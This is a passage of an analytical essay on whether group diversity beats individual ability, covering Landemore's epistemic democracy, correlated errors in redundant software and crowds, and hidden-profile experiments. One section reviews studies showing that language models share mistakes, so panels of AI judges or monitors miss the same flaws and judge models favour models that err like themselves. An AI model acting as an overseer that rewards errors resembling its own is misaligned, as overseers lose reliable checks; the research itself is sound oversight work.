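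Landemore hoped to avoid this separate question. The philosopher David Estlund thinks that some groups of citizens are certainly wiser than the public as a whole, but denies that this gives them a right to rule, since other citizens could reasonably reject their claim to expertise. Landemore regards her own answer as simpler and more radical. If the whole group judges most reliably, there is no wiser minority whose claim to power needs refuting. But if a diverse council or a slightly restricted electorate would do as well as the whole public, she still needs an argument like Estlund's, because diversity alone can't explain why everyone should have an equal vote.

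### When people want different things

Everyone in Hong and Page's model agrees on the value of each solution. Romaniega notes that political philosophers don't usually make this assumption about citizens. Without it, a diverse group may stop searching too early.

Suppose residents and shopkeepers are discussing their street, and they think of each plan only after accepting the previous one.

| Plan | Value to residents | Value to shopkeepers |
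|---|---|---|
| Leave the street as it is | 3 | 3 |
| Make it one-way | 5 | 4 |
| Close it to cars | 7 | 2 |
| Close it and build a car park nearby | 9 | 8 |

A committee of residents would go through all four plans and end with the car park. A mixed committee that requires everyone's agreement would stop at one-way traffic, because the shopkeepers would reject closing the street. It would never think of the car park, which both sides would prefer to one-way traffic. The mixed committee does worse than the committee of residents because its members want different things.

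A planner who could think of the car park while discussing one-way traffic would solve the problem. Individual ability therefore matters more when values differ, because an able person can sometimes skip the step that people would reject. Alternatively, the committee could provisionally adopt a plan by majority vote and continue from there. If the residents have a majority, this leads to the car park. But if the committee runs out of time after voting to close the street, the shopkeepers are worse off than they were before it met.

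Landemore's argument is harder to apply when no plan suits everyone. If one side wants lower taxes and the other wants better services, there may be no best solution. Landemore assumes that political decisions can be right or wrong by a standard that doesn't depend on how people made them. Her examples include peace, low infant mortality and the avoidance of famine. Almost everyone wants these things, so her argument is more convincing for these problems than for disputes over how to divide a budget.

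In a 2014 reply to her critics, Landemore says she doesn't need to assume away disagreement. Elsewhere she says that deliberation rarely produces unanimity, which is partly why a vote must follow. Romaniega quotes both remarks and sees a contradiction. Under the theorem's assumptions, a large enough random group always agrees unanimously on the best solution. If real groups rarely agree, they don't satisfy the assumptions, and Landemore can't use the theorem to show that they will do better than experts.

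This is a fair criticism of her claim that the conditions generally hold. She can still argue that deliberation improves the options before the vote, as it does when the mixed committee moves to one-way traffic. But then she needs evidence about how much progress real groups make before they disagree, which the theorem can't provide.

### Competence for problems nobody foresees

Romaniega objects more broadly that the theorem's assumptions are implausible in politics. He supports this with his own theorem, in which ability trumps diversity. He lists three propositions: that Hong and Page's framework tells us something about political decisions, that their assumptions hold, and that the assumptions of his rival theorem hold. The first two imply that diversity trumps ability, while the first and third imply the opposite, so at least one of the three must be false. He finds his own assumptions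 more plausible than Hong and Page's because his groups don't include copies and the members of his groups can disagree. He himself rejects the first proposition.

The argument doesn't refute the original theorem, because the two theorems compare different groups that work in different ways. Each theorem's assumptions could hold for some of the groups that make political decisions. The theorems contradict each other only if "diversity trumps ability" is supposed to be true in general. But Landemore needs something close to that general claim, and Romaniega shows that she can't establish it just by saying that citizens are "relatively smart". The members of his losing group fit that description too, since only one of them ever makes a solution worse, and only at one point.

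He also uses Landemore's premise about uncertainty against her, arguing that if nobody knows which problems are coming, it would be prudent to choose people competent enough to handle whatever comes. He offers a corrected version of the numbers claim, in which a group that includes everyone above some level of ability is more likely to find good answers than one that includes people regardless of ability. This version supports a form of epistocracy, so he concludes that Landemore's framework counts against her own conclusion. He doesn't endorse the corrected version, because he doesn't think the framework is informative.

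Romaniega's reply assumes that some people are competent enough in general to do well even on problems they have never seen. Landemore's second premise denies that anyone can identify such people in advance. Neither can settle this by reasoning about the theorem. In the simulations, the answer depends on how predictable the landscape is, so their disagreement is largely about how predictable political problems are.

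### The concession to experts

In 2012, Landemore accepted that different experts might know best on particular issues, but thought that the group as a whole would generally do better across the full range of issues. This is a strong argument against Plato, who wanted the same philosophers to decide everything. It is weaker against a government that leaves interest rates to economists and vaccines to immunologists, because such a government doesn't need any single group of experts to be best at everything.

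Landemore takes a different position in her 2024 draft with Sakai. They adapt Plato's allegory of the cave, in which most people see only shadows and the philosopher climbs up into the light. In their version, politics is a cave with darker and brighter areas. They argue that a diverse group of citizens should decide in the dark areas, where nobody can predict what will work, and that experts should decide near the exit, where problems are technical and predictable. A mixed group may do best in between. They conclude that Brennan and Landemore may each have been partly right in their debate, about different kinds of problems.

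This is a considerable concession, even though Protagoras already left warships to the engineers. Landemore's original argument treated politics as a whole as unpredictable, so the same kind of assembly could deal with everything. If some areas are predictable, someone has to identify them before deciding who should be in charge.

Landemore and Sakai give two existing bodies as examples of mixed groups. Parliamentary committees in Brussels bring together 45 citizens chosen by lot and 15 members of parliament, and the G1000 process has 75% citizens, with civil servants, politicians and employers making up the rest. They suggest that citizens need to be numerous to feel confident enough to deal with the experts as equals. This is plausible, but it doesn't come from the simulations, which don't model confidence. It's also doubtful that members of parliament count as experts in the relevant sense,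 since winning an election doesn't show that a person can solve the problems she is elected to deal with.

### Does newspaper uncertainty measure predictability?

To sort policies into the three areas, Landemore and Sakai propose using the economic policy uncertainty index, which Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis developed in 2016. As they describe it, the index measures how often American newspaper reports mention a policy area together with the word "uncertainty". They take a high score as a sign of low predictability, an assumption that they themselves call crude. Their averages cover January 1985 to June 2023:

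| Policy area | Average score |
|---|---|
| Health care | 132.06 |
| Entitlement programmes | 126.09 |
| Trade policy | 124.12 |
| Sovereign debt and currency crises | 112.18 |
| Taxes | 110.74 |
| Regulation | 110.45 |
| Fiscal policy | 109.54 |
| Financial regulation | 105.91 |
| Government spending | 102.24 |
| National security | 96.04 |
| Monetary policy | 95.81 |

They would leave the areas at the top to democratic decision-making, those at the bottom to experts, and those in the middle, such as taxes and regulation, to mixed groups.

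The main problem is that a newspaper can use the word "uncertainty" for several different things. If Congress spends a year arguing over a health bill, newspapers will report uncertainty about whether it will pass. Those reports reflect how hard it is to predict Congress, but the choice between experts and citizens depends on how hard it is to predict what the bill would do to patients. Economists might know quite well what each version of the bill would cost even when nobody knows which version will pass. Health care might then get a high uncertainty score because politicians disagree about it, even if its problems were fairly predictable.

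Newspapers also write more about policies that affect many readers, and a field can be unpredictable for decades without making the news. National security is near the bottom of the table, so by this measure it is among the most predictable areas, but few people would say that the course of a war is easier to foresee than the effects of a tax.

The scores may not be comparable between areas. All eleven averages lie between 95 and 133, as one would expect if each series had its own scale, with 100 as its average for some base period. A score of 132 would then mean only that health care appears with "uncertainty" more often than in the base period. If one area went from 100 such articles a month to 110, and another from 10 to 13, the first would score 110 and the second 130, although newspapers still linked the first with uncertainty more than eight times as often. Anyone using the table to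 compare areas would first have to rule this out.

Landemore and Sakai support their ranking with a classification by the political scientist Theodore Lowi. Redistributive policies, such as food stamps and public health insurance, affect a wide range of people, while distributive policies, such as defence procurement, directly benefit only a few. They think these wide effects make redistributive policies less predictable. But national security also includes decisions about war, which affect everyone. They also suggest that monetary policy directly benefits a narrow range of people, but interest rates affect anyone with a mortgage, savings or a job. The number of people a policy affects may be a good reason to consult them, but it doesn't measure how predictable the policy is.

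A better test would follow from Grim and colleagues' definition of expertise. It could ask specialists in each area to predict the effects of many policies, then check whether those who did well on the first half of the policies also did well on the second. It would also have to compare the specialists with ordinary citizens and with a simple rule, such as predicting no change. In Landemore and Sakai's account, asset managers fail this kind of comparison. People pay them 1 to 2% of their wealth every year, though there is no evidence that the managers' skills enable them to beat a basic index fund over the long run.

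Such a test would probably assign some questions within a policy area to experts and others to citizens. Central bankers may be good at predicting how an interest rate will affect inflation over the next year and bad at predicting a financial crisis. Even excellent predictions can't show how much unemployment a country should accept in return for lower inflation. An average score for "monetary policy" therefore wouldn't show which questions to leave to experts.

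## How shared errors create blind spots, and what a different reviewer is worth

Even in a field where experts predict well, a panel of experts alone can miss a flaw that a less able outsider would notice. How much the outsider adds depends on how much the experts' mistakes overlap.

### The arithmetic of misses

Suppose five experts check plans for fatal flaws, and each misses 10% of them. If their misses are independent, the chance that a flaw gets past all five is 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

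Now suppose that all five experts share half of their misses, perhaps because they learned from the same textbook. These shared misses make up 5% of all flaws. The experts' other misses are independent, so all five almost never miss the same one. The panel therefore misses about 5% of all flaws, 5,000 times as many as before, although each expert is just as good.

Adding a sixth expert of the same kind doesn't help, because she has the same blind spot. Better training may not help either. If it eliminated every miss except the shared ones, each expert would miss 5% of flaws instead of 10%, but the panel would still miss the same 5%.

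An outsider who misses 40% of flaws, independently of the experts, is four times as likely as any one of them to overlook a flaw. But she finds 60% of the flaws in their blind spot, so the six together miss 2%. An employer who chose the sixth reviewer by test score would reject her and hire another expert, who would find nothing the first five had missed.

Suppose a group of experts misses 5% of flaws and adds another reviewer. Her overall score matters less than how many of the flaws missed by the experts she catches. If she misses only 10% of those, the group misses 0.5% of all flaws, even if she catches none of the others. If she learned from the same textbook as the experts and misses 90% of them, the group misses 4.5%.

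### The price in false alarms

These figures assume that any one reviewer can stop a plan by objecting, so one reviewer can also stop a sound plan by mistake. If each of the five experts mistakenly objects to 10% of sound plans, independently of the others, the panel approves 0.9⁵, or 59%, of sound plans and stops the other 41%.

The five experts in this example tend to miss the same flaws, so a panel of all five catches few more than one expert would. Their false alarms don't overlap, so each additional expert increases the number of sound plans stopped. The table compares this panel with others, assuming that the outsider also raises false alarms 10% of the time.

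| Panel and rule | Flaws missed | Sound plans stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One expert | 10% | 10% |
| Five experts, one objection is enough | 5% | 41% |
| Five experts and the outsider, one objection is enough | 2% | 47% |
| One expert and the outsider, one objection is enough | 4% | 19% |
| Five experts, two must object | 5% | 8% |
| Five experts and the outsider, any two must object | 5% | 11% |
| Five experts and the outsider, two experts or the outsider must object | 2% | 17% |

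One expert and the outsider do better than five experts on both counts. The pair would stop fewer sound plans than the five experts even if the outsider raised false alarms 30% of the time.

Whether a new member is worth having depends on what the two kinds of mistake cost. Let p be the share of plans with a fatal flaw, L the loss if one gets through, and C the cost of stopping a sound plan. Adding the outsider to the five experts catches 3% more of the flaws and stops 5.9% more of the sound plans, so she is worth having if

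p × 0.03 × L > (1 − p) × 0.059 × C

If one plan in 100 has a fatal flaw, L must be at least about 195 times C. A reactor accident could easily cost 195 times as much as a month's delay, but a misprint in a brochure wouldn't. By the same calculation, adding four more experts to the first is worthwhile only if L is more than about 600 times C.

The harm from a false alarm, C, depends largely on what happens after an objection. If the plan goes back for a week of tests, C is small, and even a reviewer who objects too readily may be worth having. If an objection ends the plan permanently, C can be as large as L. For example, wrongly rejecting a vaccine may lead to as many deaths as approving a dangerous one.

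Requiring a second objection reduces false alarms. It works very well for the five experts, because when one of them sees a real flaw, the others nearly always see it too. But it makes the outsider useless. She is there to find flaws nobody else sees, so no one will second her objection, and the group misses 5% again. Her lone objection has to count, as it does under the last rule in the table. Even that rule may not be enough, since real groups sometimes ignore a lone dissenter.

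### Why separate work doesn't produce separate mistakes

Engineers have worried about shared errors for decades. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and uses the majority result. With three versions, two correct ones outvote a faulty one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), the method dates from 1978 and has been used mostly in safety-critical work because writing N versions costs about N times as much as writing one.

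The idea of software redundancy came from hardware, where a spare pump helps because two pumps seldom wear out at the same moment. But design faults don't come from wear, and *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* explains that extra versions of a program help only to the degree that these faults cause independent failures.

In 1985, Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published a model of why they often don't. Let θ(x) be the probability that a team's program fails on input x. The teams never talk to each other, so on any given input two programs both fail with a probability of θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

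P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

If the failures were independent, only the first term would remain. The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult, so if some inputs are harder than others, even programs written in complete isolation will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

The same holds for people who review plans. Suppose 90% of flaws are easy and each reviewer misses 5% of them, while the other 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 55% of them. Each reviewer still misses 10% of all flaws on average. But two reviewers both miss 3.25% of flaws, instead of the 1% expected if their errors were independent. Five reviewers all miss 0.5%, about 500 times the 0.001% expected under independence. This can happen even if the reviewers never learned from the same textbook, because the hard flaws are hard for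 all of them. The opening example is an extreme case, in which 5% of flaws are invisible to every expert.

Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to teams that use different methods. What is difficult with method A may be easy with method B, so each method has its own θ:

P(both fail) = (average of θ_A) × (average of θ_B) + covariance of θ_A and θ_B

Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two reviewers who use different methods can miss fewer flaws together than they would if their errors were independent. Suppose the tenth of flaws that are hard to find with method A are easy to find with method B, and vice versa. Each reviewer still misses 10% of flaws, but one using A and one using B together miss only 0.75%, compared with 3.25% for two reviewers who use the same method.

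These formulas also imply that a mixed pair is never worse than the average of an A pair and a B pair, but it can be worse than the better of those two pairs. If B reviewers miss everything that A reviewers tend to miss, and other errors too, two A reviewers are the best choice. As in the Hong-Page model, a different method is valuable only if it works where the usual one fails.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

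Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers working independently wrote 27 versions of a program from the same requirements, and each version went through one million automated tests. If two programs each fail on one input in 10,000 and their failures are independent, both should fail on the same input only once in 100 million, so a million tests would probably produce no shared failures.

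Many of the versions failed on the same inputs. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes on his blog, Knight and Leveson conclude that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level". They limit this conclusion to the problem in their experiment.

Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson accused them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* of making inaccurate statements about the work. The experiment showed that writing programs separately doesn't guarantee that they fail independently, though one experiment can't show that all programs fail together. Anyone who relies on independence therefore has to provide evidence for it.

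Extra versions can still help despite this result. In the example with easy and hard flaws, two reviewers together miss only a third as many flaws as one reviewer, though that is three times as many as they would miss if their errors were independent. The danger is that an engineer will assume independence, multiply two small failure rates, and underestimate how often both versions fail.

Independence is hardest to demonstrate where it matters most, in systems that must almost never fail. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for such systems, and that the informal arguments for it are too weak to take it as an axiom. If a system may fail only once in a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, nobody can wait to see whether its versions fail together. A panel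 that reviews rare and catastrophic risks has the same problem, because it will see too few disasters to learn what its members all overlook.

### Shared errors in estimates

When a group averages its members' estimates, a shared error takes the form of a bias in one direction. The formula from the example of the ox, which Hong and Page call the diversity prediction theorem, shows what averaging can and can't remove. It is easy to derive. Let s be one member's guess, c the average of all the guesses, and t the truth. Then

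s − t = (s − c) + (c − t)

(s − t)² = (s − c)² + 2(s − c)(c − t) + (c − t)²

Now average the last line over all members. The middle term disappears, because the differences between the guesses and their own average add up to zero. What remains can be rearranged as

(c − t)² = average of (s − t)² − average of (s − c)²

or, in words, crowd error equals average individual error minus diversity. All three are squared quantities. The theorem holds for any set of guesses, however foolish, so it can't by itself show that crowds are wise. In each of these groups, the truth is 10:

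| Guesses | Crowd's average | Average individual error | Diversity | Crowd error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 10, 15 | 10.33 | 13.67 | 13.56 | 0.11 |
| 13, 17, 21 | 17 | 59.67 | 10.67 | 49 |
| 9, 17, 25 | 17 | 91.67 | 42.67 | 49 |

The group that guessed 6, 10 and 15 did well because its errors nearly cancelled, as they did with the ox. The guesses of 13, 17 and 21 differed from each other almost as much, but all were too high.

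The group with guesses of 9, 17 and 25 is four times as diverse as the one with 13, 17 and 21, yet its crowd error is the same. Spreading the guesses added 32 to both the diversity and the average individual error. Romaniega pointed out in his objection to Landemore that this is typical. Diversity cannot exceed the average individual error, since the crowd error would then be negative, so a very diverse group must also have a large average individual error. In one of his two-guess examples, diversity more than triples and the crowd error becomes more than forty times larger.

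Romaniega criticises a lecture in which Page says that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. This doesn't follow from the theorem, because a diverse crowd can still be badly wrong if its average individual error is much larger than its diversity. Page is more careful in his book *The Diversity Bonus*, where he writes that choosing the most diverse group makes even less sense than choosing the most accurate individuals. He recommends the group whose diversity comes closest to its average error. That is correct, but an employer can identify this group only on questions whose answers she already knows, and it may not do equally well on new ones.

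An estimator who errs differently from the rest of a group can help it more than a more accurate one can, and the same is true of reviewers. Suppose the group that guessed 13, 17 and 21, when the true value was 10, adds a fourth member. A second person who guesses 13 reduces the crowd error from 49 to 36. Someone who guesses 2 reduces it to about 11, even though she is further from the truth than the average member, because her guess is too low and the others are too high. Someone who guesses 18 is just as far off as she is, but would make the crowd error slightly larger.

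The same reasoning shows how little a large group may gain from its size. Suppose that individual errors vary equally around zero and that any two members' errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging n of their estimates is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

When people's errors have a correlation of 0.5, ten people are worth about 1.8 independent ones, and even a million are worth no more than two. In general, the limit is 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation.

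### Language models that make the same mistakes

Many people now ask several language models the same question, or have one model check another's work, hoping that models from different companies will make different mistakes. Researchers can test this more thoroughly with models than with human panels, because they can ask hundreds of models the same thousands of questions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. In a public collection of answers from 71 models to 14,042 questions, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second public collection, covering 349 models and 12,032 questions, it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

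Among the 71 models, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often, but agreement rose by about 5 points for each standard deviation increase in either model's accuracy. Choosing the best model from each company is therefore not a reliable way to get models that make different mistakes.

Kim and colleagues also had language models rank job applicants. They simulated a market in which each of 20 firms used a randomly chosen model and interviewed its top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had chosen independently, the share would have been 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%. Some of these rejections were correct, because every firm had the same job description and should have turned down unsuitable applicants. But if the models undervalue an applicant, that applicant can't count on another firm to notice the mistake.

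Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured overlap differently. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions even if they are independent, so simple agreement overstates how similar they are. Their measure, called CAPA, corrects for this:

CAPA = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

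The measure equals 0 for models that agree only as often as their accuracy would predict, and it accounts for each model's confidence in each answer. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped.

They also asked nine models to judge free-text answers by 39 others, without giving them the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own. The correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84, and a smaller correlation remained for every judge after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the models being judged. One judge, a large model from the Qwen family, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of those by a more accurate model from another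 family. A reviewer who shares an author's misconception will think the resulting mistake is correct.

Neither study proves that the models think alike. Mistakes can also overlap because some questions are harder, as in the Eckhardt-Lee model, or because a multiple-choice question has one very tempting wrong answer. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain their whole trend. When the members of a panel share an error, the flaw gets through whatever the cause.

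### When every model is wrong

A panel's blind spot depends on how often all its members fail at once. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli counted their majority answer as correct. If the models' errors had been independent, their majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72% of the time, and the best single model did almost as well. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine together were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters.

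Using models from different companies didn't help much here either. The most closely correlated pair was a Claude model from Anthropic and a Gemini model from Google. When all nine models gave the same answer, it was wrong 9% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if the models had been independent.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including recent ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. On 5.2% of the competition mathematics problems, every model was wrong. So no method that picks one of the models' answers, whether by voting or by sending each question to the most suitable model, can get more than 94.8% of the full set right.

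Chen also proves that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail together. Suppose three reviewers each miss 10 of 100 flaws, and any two of them have five misses in common. If those five are the same for every pair, the panel misses five flaws. If each pair shares a different five, at least one reviewer catches each flaw, even though the individual scores and pairwise correlations are the same as before. In Chen's data, a standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted that all 67 models would fail together on about 2% of problems, less than half the actual rate.

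That rate is based on only 17 problems, so the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Other studies with different tasks give similar figures. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) tested four models on 3,000 yes-or-no questions about the world's writing systems, and *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested fifteen models on legal questions.

| Study | Models | Task | All models wrong |
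|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | Relations between sentences | 5.1% |
| Chen | 67 | Competition mathematics | 5.2% |
| *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* | 4 | Features of writing systems | 5.7% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | Colombian law | 1.6% |

The low figure for Colombian law may be misleading. If each question had four options, at least one of fifteen models guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, about as often as with the real models. The format matters in Chen's data too, where all the models failed on 12.7% of graduate-level science questions when they had no list of options. A reviewer looking for unknown flaws has no such list either, so this result is probably more relevant to oversight.

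The legal study also shows how a group can waste its members' knowledge. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%. On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option, so they often outvoted the models that were right. The rule that required a second objection wasted knowledge in the same way. If someone could look up each disputed answer, the minority's knowledge would not be lost.

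Shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging numerical estimates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), fifteen small models made rough estimates of unknown quantities. The errors of different models had a correlation of 0.59, so thirty estimates were worth about 1.65 independent ones. A mistake in the answer key can look like a shared error, because every good model will disagree with the key. An audit found possible mistakes in 5.5% of the key's answers, but removing these changed the models' shared error by only about 5%.

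All these studies use questions with known answers. They show that today's models often get the same questions wrong, but they don't measure what share of the flaws in a new reactor design or AI system a panel of models would miss.

### Teams of different AI models

Singer, who proposed the coverage measure, and Garzino Demo argue in *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026) that developers should build communities of different AI models instead of a single superintelligent one. They think such a community would search more widely, take longer to settle on a wrong idea, and let some members take risks while others check the evidence. They also expect it to avoid the personal friction that makes diverse human teams difficult. Their evidence consists of cases from the history of science and models of human groups, including Hong and Page's, and they report no experiments with AI models.

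If a model lacks some piece of chemical knowledge, asking it to play devil's advocate against its own work won't supply that knowledge, because the critic has the same gap. The "experts" inside many current models are not independent reviewers either, since developers train them together for a common goal.

Their proposals are harder to assess. They suggest making agents differ by adding randomness to their answers, giving them different roles, or using different training data and designs. The first two leave the underlying model unchanged, so by their own argument they should do little about gaps in its knowledge. A model playing an economist and a political theorist may raise different points in each role, but it has the same knowledge in both.

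Different training data and designs are more promising, but there is little evidence yet on how different the models must be. Kohli's seven families weren't different enough, and Goel and colleagues' preliminary analysis suggests that changing a model's architecture may not make it different enough either. There is some evidence that differences help. Chen found that a mixed group of models did better than repeated answers from a single model of the same quality. Goel and colleagues trained stronger models on answers from weaker ones, and the stronger models improved more when the two made different mistakes.

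*Artificial collectives of specialists and generalists excel at different tasks* (Meluso, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments, but with simple search programs instead of language models. Groups of two to sixteen agents worked on 30 mathematical tasks. "Specialists" could take account of only a few other agents' actions, while "generalists" could take account of many. When agents could search widely at each step, all-specialist groups of eight scored 6.7% higher than all-generalist groups. When each agent could make only tiny changes, the generalists scored 7.3% higher. Generalists also did better on tasks that required coordination. These results concern who should pay attention to whom, but the specialists don't have different knowledge, so the study can't show whether a mixed team would have fewer blind spots.

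Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney (2026) review research on groups of people and AI systems in *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* and conclude that diversity and size both help a group up to a point, then start to harm it. Beyond that point, more variety mainly makes it harder to work together. It is therefore doubtful that AI teams avoid the drawbacks of diversity as completely as Singer and Garzino Demo expect, since agents can cause trouble by misreading each other's work even without personal friction.

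### Are people more independent?

An organisation could reduce its blind spots by adding people to a panel of AI models if the errors of human reviewers overlap less than those of the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. It cites earlier research that puts the correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. Three forecasters are worth about 1.2 independent ones at a correlation of 0.77, and about 2.1 at 0.2. But the human figures come from different questions, which may explain part of the gap.

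Kohli compared people and models on the same sentences. By his estimate, ten people are worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters, roughly twice as many as the nine models. However, he drew ten of the hundred labels at random for each item, so his estimate leaves out any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes across items. He also counted the majority's label as the truth, so if most of the hundred people misread a sentence in the same way, a model that read it properly was marked wrong.

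## What experiments and inquiries found in real groups

In Hong and Page's model, the whole group immediately recognises a better solution when one member finds it. In most real committees, a member who knows something important has to mention it, and the rest have to believe her. How often both happen in experiments depends on whether the group is searching for a solution, estimating a quantity or choosing between a few options.

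### Facts that never reach the group

In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) had groups of four students read about three imaginary candidates for student body president and then meet to pick the best. Each candidate had 16 traits and policies, which other students had rated beforehand. Candidate A had more good points than B or C and the same number of bad ones.

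In some groups, everyone read the full profiles. In others, Stasser and Titus split the facts so that each member got a misleading selection. In one version, this made B look better than A:

| | A's full profile | What each member read about A | B's full profile | What each member read about B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good points | 8 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Neutral points | 4 | 4 | 8 | 5 |
| Bad points | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

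Each of the four members read a different pair of A's good points and a different one of B's bad points, so together they had all the information. They were also warned in the instructions that their colleagues might have information they lacked.

Of the 18 groups that read the full profiles, 83% chose A, compared with only 18% of the 38 groups with split facts. Discussion didn't correct the mistake. In the version above, the share of students who preferred B rose from 61% before the discussion to 75% afterwards. The seven groups with split facts that did choose A each happened to include at least two members who had favoured him from the start.

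Stasser and Titus explain this partly by probability. Suppose each member has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact she knows. A fact that all four know then has a 1 − 0.7⁴, or 76%, chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 30% chance. On average, the group hears 2.4 of A's eight good points and about three of his four bad ones. For B, it hears about three of his four good points and 1.2 of his four bad ones. The discussion therefore makes B look better, even if every member is honest and open-minded.

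Members also tend to remember and argue for whatever supports their current favourite. In the groups whose facts were split among members, students recalled more of the winner's good points after the discussion than before it, although most had already read those points.

Psychologists call this kind of problem a hidden profile. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012), in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, combined 65 studies and found that groups with split facts were eight times less likely to find the best option than groups with full information. Groups that discussed more of the unshared facts tended to make better decisions. Winquist and Larson (1998), in *Information pooling*, had groups of three work out which of two professors someone had nominated for a teaching award. The groups spent more time on facts everyone knew, but only the amount of unshared information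 they discussed affected the quality of their decisions.

Sharing all the facts would not solve the problem, because people give more weight to new facts that agree with their first impression. In later experiments, this tendency alone would have led almost half of the groups to the wrong choice, even with all the relevant information available.

A hidden profile is harder than the problems in Hong and Page's model, where at least one member can see the improvement alone. In the candidate experiment, usually nobody can see that A is best until the members combine what they know. The low success rates count against Landemore's assumption that deliberation puts a group's scattered knowledge to use, but they don't show that groups ignore a colleague who already has the answer. Choosing people with different information can even make the problem worse, since more of the facts are then known to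 only one person.

In *Discovery of Hidden Profiles by Decision-Making Groups*, Stasser and Dennis Stewart (1992) gave groups of students a murder mystery, with the crucial clues split among the members. They told some groups that the evidence was sufficient to identify the murderer and others that it might not be. About two-thirds of the groups that expected a definite solution found the culprit, compared with about a third of the others. Believing that there is a right answer apparently keeps a group looking for it, when it would otherwise treat the matter as a judgment and settle for agreement.

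Friendship can help too. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale found that groups of strangers were best at identifying a suspect when everyone had the same clues. When each member had clues the others lacked, groups of friends and groups of two friends and a stranger did better. The strangers tended to add up their separate opinions, while the friends pooled their information. It is harder to get this benefit in a varied group, because people with very different backgrounds seldom know each other well at first.

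Groups have much less trouble recognizing a correct answer when members can check it. Patrick Laughlin and colleagues (2006) gave people puzzles in which each letter stood for a number. People had to work out the code by proposing sums and seeing the results, so anyone could check whether a proposed code fit the sums. Groups of three, four and five solved these puzzles better than the best of the same number of people working alone.

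### Outsiders who solve problems

Scientific contests provide some of the best evidence that diversity helps in searching for solutions. In *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*, Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 problems posted on InnoCentive, a website where firms offer prizes for solutions to research problems. The problems came from the laboratories of 26 firms, whose own scientists had already tried and failed to solve most of them. Outsiders solved 49, or about 30%.

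Jeppesen and Lakhani asked people who had submitted solutions how far the problem lay from their own field, on a scale from 1 to 7. Each point further from their field raised the odds of winning by 3.3%. In one case from outside their data, a physicist used electromagnetism to solve what a firm thought was a chemistry problem. Solved problems had attracted an average of 16.8 submissions, compared with 7 for unsolved ones.

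Both findings fit the idea of coverage, since outsiders bring different methods and more entrants bring more methods. But the firms mainly posted problems that their own experts couldn't solve, so the contests can't show how often a firm would do better to ask outsiders first.

Among the respondents, 65% had a PhD, and people who listed fewer scientific interests were somewhat more likely to win. A typical successful outsider was thus a specialist from another field rather than an ordinary citizen. Only about a tenth of the respondents had worked in a team, and the firm's scientists decided which entry was good enough, so the contests resemble a tournament more than a deliberation.

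The statistical evidence is also weaker than the study's fame suggests. Only 39 winners answered the survey, and the 3.3% estimate is significant only at the 10% level. Women were much more likely to win than men, but that result rests on seven female winners. Jeppesen and Lakhani attribute it to women's position outside the scientific establishment. However, women who opened a problem were less likely than men to submit a solution, so those who did may have been surer of their answers.

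Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2021), in *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, studied a different task, in which people with a stake in the striped bass fishery described how it works. Researchers can record such people's ideas as a map. An angler might draw an arrow from "water temperature" to "bait fish" and another from "bait fish" to "bass", and mark how strong each effect is. Researchers can then combine several people's maps into one.

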